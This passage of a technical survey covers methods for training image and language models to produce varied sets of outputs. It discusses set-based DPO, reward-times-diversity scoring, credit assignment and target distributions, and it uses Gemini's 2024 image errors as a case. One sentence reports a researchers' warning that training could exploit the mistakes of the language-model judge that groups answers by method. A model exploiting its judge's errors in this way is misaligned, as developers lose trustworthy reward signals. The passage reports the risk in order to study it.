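| Multi-sample DPO, sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

The gender index can be at most 0.5 and the race index at most 0.67. A gender index of 0.353 corresponds to a 77 to 23 split, compared with 94 to 6 before training. Imitation alone reached the equivalent of 80 to 20, so most of the improvement didn't depend on comparing sets.

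For fiction, Wang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to write in five named genres and used its stories as the preferred sets. The rejected sets were stories by the older Llama 2 7B, which got no instructions about genre. Multi-sample IPO, trained on sets of five, gave a KL divergence from an even spread of genres of 0.050, compared with 0.125 for ordinary IPO. With DPO, the multi-sample version reduced the divergence less, from 0.170 to 0.142 with sets of five and to 0.126 with sets of three. GPT-4o rated the quality of the stories between 10.7 and 11.5 out of 14 for the multi-sample versions and about 10.6 for the ordinary versions.

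Comparing sets also improved ordinary instruction-following, but only by compensating for bad labels. The preferred answers came from Llama 3 70B and the rejected ones from the 8B model, though the smaller model's answer is sometimes better. Averaging over several answers makes such mistakes rarer. If the larger model gives the better answer 60% of the time and quality follows a bell curve, the average quality of five of its answers will be higher than that of five from the smaller model about 71% of the time. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, which was meant to remove these mistakes, comparing sets had no advantage over comparing single answers.

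No rater chose any of the preferred sets in these experiments. The loss doesn't aim at the distribution in those sets either. Suppose the reference model draws women in 10% of its pictures of engineers, half the pictures in the preferred sets show women, and the rejected sets come from the reference model. If all pictures of women have one implicit reward and all pictures of men another, large sets give

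$$\bar s_+ - \bar s_- = (0.5 - 0.1)\,\big(s_{\text{woman}} - s_{\text{man}}\big)$$

The DPO version's loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so with enough training the model would draw only women. The IPO version stops at a fixed gap, but that gives an even split only if the developer sets $c$ to 0.88. In the picture experiment, training stopped well before the model overshot. For random numbers, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards giving the preferred responses a higher probability, which pulls the model towards matching the preferred sets.

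*PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) develops a similar method for pictures and shows why choosing between sets drawn from the model may not be enough. Stable Diffusion XL drew no women in 100 pictures of an engineer and six in 100 pictures of a doctor. Even for doctors, only about one in 7,000 sets of ten pictures would have five women, so raters would almost never see a balanced set to prefer. *PopAlign* instead makes the preferred sets by adding words such as "female" or "Asian" to the prompt, and checks the pictures with a classifier. Training cut its measure of gender imbalance from 0.417 to 0.184. If the target is an even split, that is like moving from about 80/20 to about 63/37.

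### Crediting the members of a set

Set reinforcement learning doesn't need preferred sets, but it does need a score for every set that the model produces. Hamid and colleagues multiply a set's average reward by its diversity:

$$f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n) = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x,y_i)\right] d(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Both factors range from 0 to 1, so a set needs some success and some variety to score well. In the version that Orney and colleagues use for mathematics, diversity is the number of different methods in the set divided by the number of answers:

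| Four answers | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, one method | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All correct, two methods | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three correct with two methods, one wrong with a third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| All wrong, four methods | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third set ranks above the second, although one of its answers is wrong. Both teams want this ranking, because a new method that fails at first may succeed later in training. The same rule would be bad for deciding how a finished model should answer medical questions.

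Hamid and colleagues give every response in a set the same learning signal, the set's score minus the average score of such sets. This reinforces a poor response in a good set as much as the others, so it takes many sets to identify which responses tend to raise the score. They tested the method on five grid-world tasks, in which an agent moves between rooms and follows instructions such as picking up a ball. On the pickup task, the method succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 33% for PPO, the standard algorithm it modifies, and 56% for the best alternative. It also did best on two other tasks and came within a percentage point of the best alternative on the remaining two.

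Orney and colleagues found a way to learn more from each response. Eight responses, for example, can form 70 sets of four, and each response belongs to 35 of them. A response's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

Suppose a model draws two women and six men, and a pair of pictures scores 1 if the two differ in gender and 0 if they don't. Of the 28 possible pairs, 12 differ, so the average score is 0.43. A given woman appears in seven pairs, six of which differ, for an average of 0.86. Each picture's credit is the average for its pairs minus the overall average, so each picture of a woman gets +0.43 and each picture of a man gets −0.14. If the model draws four of each, every credit is zero. These credits change with the policy, like the policy-dependent scores described earlier.

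Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 53,000 mathematics problems. They compared their method with GRPO, a common algorithm that rewards each response according to how far it beats the average for its prompt, and with a version of GRPO that adds a diversity bonus. With many attempts per problem, their method solved up to 20% more of some test sets. Both GRPO versions fell behind the untrained model after as few as 32 attempts.

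A diversity bonus can fail because its effect depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the bonus is at most half a point. Once the model is right more than half the time, a wrong answer can't earn positive credit, however original it is. Multiplying reward by diversity avoids this problem, because a wrong answer with a new method can still raise the scores of sets that contain correct answers.

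A language model judged which answers used the same method, and Orney and colleagues warn that training could exploit its mistakes. *SPIRAL* (2026) needs no such judge because it uses set reinforcement learning without a diversity function.

### What independent draws cannot do

As the earlier formula $2p(1-p)$ implies, no training method can make independently drawn pictures of men and women differ more than half the time. More generally, if responses fall into $m$ kinds with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, two independent draws are of the same kind with probability

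$$\sum_{i=1}^m p_i^2 \ge \frac{1}{m}$$

With ten kinds, for example, two draws differ at most 90% of the time. Larger sets make some goals easier to meet. Ten pictures from an evenly split model will include at least one woman and one man 99.8% of the time, but exactly five of each only 25% of the time. Raters who insist on five of each would reject three quarters of the sets, and more training wouldn't lower that share.

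The derivation of multi-sample DPO doesn't account for this limit. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives each set a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the set's reward. Suppose a pair of pictures earns 1 if it shows one woman and one man and 0 if the two match, the reference model is evenly split, and β is 0.1. The best distribution over pairs would then produce mixed pairs 99.995% of the time. A model that samples each picture independently can't do this, so replacing the probability of a pair with the product of its pictures' probabilities changes the problem.

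A model can guarantee variety if it produces the responses together, for example by writing ten jokes as one list. Raters can then compare whole lists, and developers can train on those comparisons with standard RLHF because each list is a single response. This may be the simplest approach for a user who wants several options.

Learning which items made a list good is harder. *CASI* (2026) studies systems that generate several searches together and get one reward for all of them. Its method re-evaluates the results with different subsets of the searches and credits each search with its Shapley value, its average contribution over every order in which the searches could be added. In a seven-day test on 10% of live traffic, the trained system raised the main measure of value to advertisers by 3.5%. But with a different evaluation system, the method did no better than scoring each search by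 itself.

A list doesn't help if a hundred users each ask for one picture of an engineer. To guarantee a balanced total, the developer would need software that counts the pictures across users and determines what the model draws next. Without that software, the developer can control only the chance of each kind of picture.

### Targets that need fewer judgments of sets

People can also guide variety by answering easier questions, such as which of two items is more like a third. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses such answers to learn a map that places similar items close together. The method then divides the map into cells and searches for the best item in each cell, so that the finished set is varied.

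The answers about pictures came from a model trained on people's similarity judgments, and the researchers simulated the answers for the robot tasks. In a blind study, 58% of users preferred the resulting sets of pictures, while 32% preferred sets chosen only for how well each picture matched the prompt. Users also found the new sets more diverse, by 67% to 25%. But the method searches for good pictures without retraining the image model, so someone who asks the model for one picture gets the same distribution as before. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar way to learn a diversity measure, and also finds that the measure fits people's requirements better than one learned without their feedback.

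If the developer already knows what share of pictures should show women, a fixed score for single pictures can produce it. The KL penalty makes this possible, because it holds the policy at a mixture. Let ρ be the reference model's share of women and $t$ the target. From the earlier formula for the best policy, a picture of a woman needs a bonus of

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right]$$

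Raising the share from 6% to 22% with β at 0.1 requires a bonus of 0.15. The share is sensitive to errors in the bonus, since a bonus of 0.30 would raise it to 56%. Each prompt also needs its own bonus. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021) presents a general method of this kind. The developer states how often certain features should appear, and the method looks for the distribution closest to the original model's that meets those targets.

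*Sample What You Say* corrects the model continually instead of fixing a bonus in advance. The prompt states the target, and the model produces a group of responses. Scoring the whole group by its distance from the target gives GRPO nothing to learn from, because every response gets the same score and GRPO subtracts the group's average. The method instead gives response $i$, with outcome $x_i$, a credit of

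$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of that outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other responses. Suppose the target is 22% women and three of 50 pictures show women. Each of these three gets a credit of 0.36, because only two of the other 49 pictures show women, and each picture of a man gets −0.32. Near the target, the credits are close to zero, so training doesn't push the model towards an even split.

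A small model told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time gave heads a probability of 68% before this training and 4% after it. On families of distributions that it hadn't seen in training, its error fell by 36%. Directly training the model to copy the stated probabilities reduced this error almost as much, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 51% to 28%. After this training, the score was 53%.

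The target distribution can also come from data. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models on tasks with a range of valid answers, such as opinion surveys. The resulting models had the best-calibrated probabilities in 9 of 15 comparisons with pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

Finally, developers can keep ordinary rewards and add a bonus for diversity. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each response adds to its group's diversity by removing the response and measuring again, using an embedding model to judge similarity. Adding this bonus to GRPO raised a mathematics model's average single-attempt accuracy on six tests from 47.2% to 52.8%. A diversity bonus can therefore help even when the user sees only one answer, although Orney and colleagues got poor results from theirs.

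These methods leave the main decisions to different people:

| Approach | Who decides what a good set is |
|---|---|
| Comparing sets with DPO | The researchers who build the preferred sets |
| Scoring sets by reward and diversity | The researchers who write the score, and the model that groups the responses |
| Learning similarity from people | Raters decide what counts as different, and the developer decides how much variety to produce |
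| Stating the target | Whoever writes the prompt or sets the percentages |
| Learning from varied data | The people who gave the answers, and the researchers who chose the data |
| Adding a diversity bonus | The developer who chooses the similarity measure and the size of the bonus |

### When Gemini's variety went wrong

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini assistant's ability to make pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform, and requests for America's founding fathers had produced similar errors. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

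The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" is much more specific than "a software engineer". The errors were also visible in single pictures, so a rater could have given those pictures low scores without seeing a set. A rater who was asked only whether a set was diverse might have given it a high score.

Multiplying accuracy by diversity wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Under Orney and colleagues' formula, four accurate pictures of white soldiers score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Replacing two of them with inaccurate pictures of soldiers of two other races raises the score to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.38. A developer could fix this by counting only accurate pictures towards diversity, which would lower the second score to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13.

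In its explanation, Google didn't say that it trained Gemini on scores for sets, so the episode isn't direct evidence about that kind of training. Li, Singh and Grover do provide direct evidence. They left out prompts such as "the president of the United States in the 1800s", because people might object to a varied set. When they tested prompts that specified a gender or race, the share of pictures that didn't match the prompt rose from about 1 in 500 before their training to about 1 in 50 afterwards.

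### Sets chosen by raters

People have compared many sets of images, but mainly to evaluate models. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) collected 24,591 ratings of pairs of sets from 20 people and used them to rank image models and test automatic measures of diversity. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three people compared each pair of sets. They rated the two sets as the same in 26% of comparisons on one collection of prompts, and in 17% and 12% on two harder collections.

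Literature searches found no study that trained a model on human raters' choices between sets. *PopAlign* comes close, since its introduction mentions human labelers, but the training sets it describes came from edited prompts and a classifier. People judged only the finished model's pictures, which they generally found fairer than the original model's and about as good.

Cost is one obstacle, though perhaps not a decisive one for a large developer. With five raters per pair, the 24,591 ratings cover fewer than 5,000 comparisons, while InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. Unbalanced models are another obstacle, because raters can't choose a balanced set if the model almost never produces one.

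Li, Singh and Grover suggest a procedure that would get around this. A person starts with a set of pictures, and the system repeatedly offers to replace one of them. The person accepts changes that make the set fairer and stops when it seems balanced. The researchers left this for future work because of the expense.

A developer could also use the procedure to test directly whether raters have a target in mind, by giving the same rater ten pictures of male engineers one day and ten of female engineers another day. If the rater stops at three women the first time and seven the second, the result depends on the starting set, and the developer shouldn't use either number as a target.
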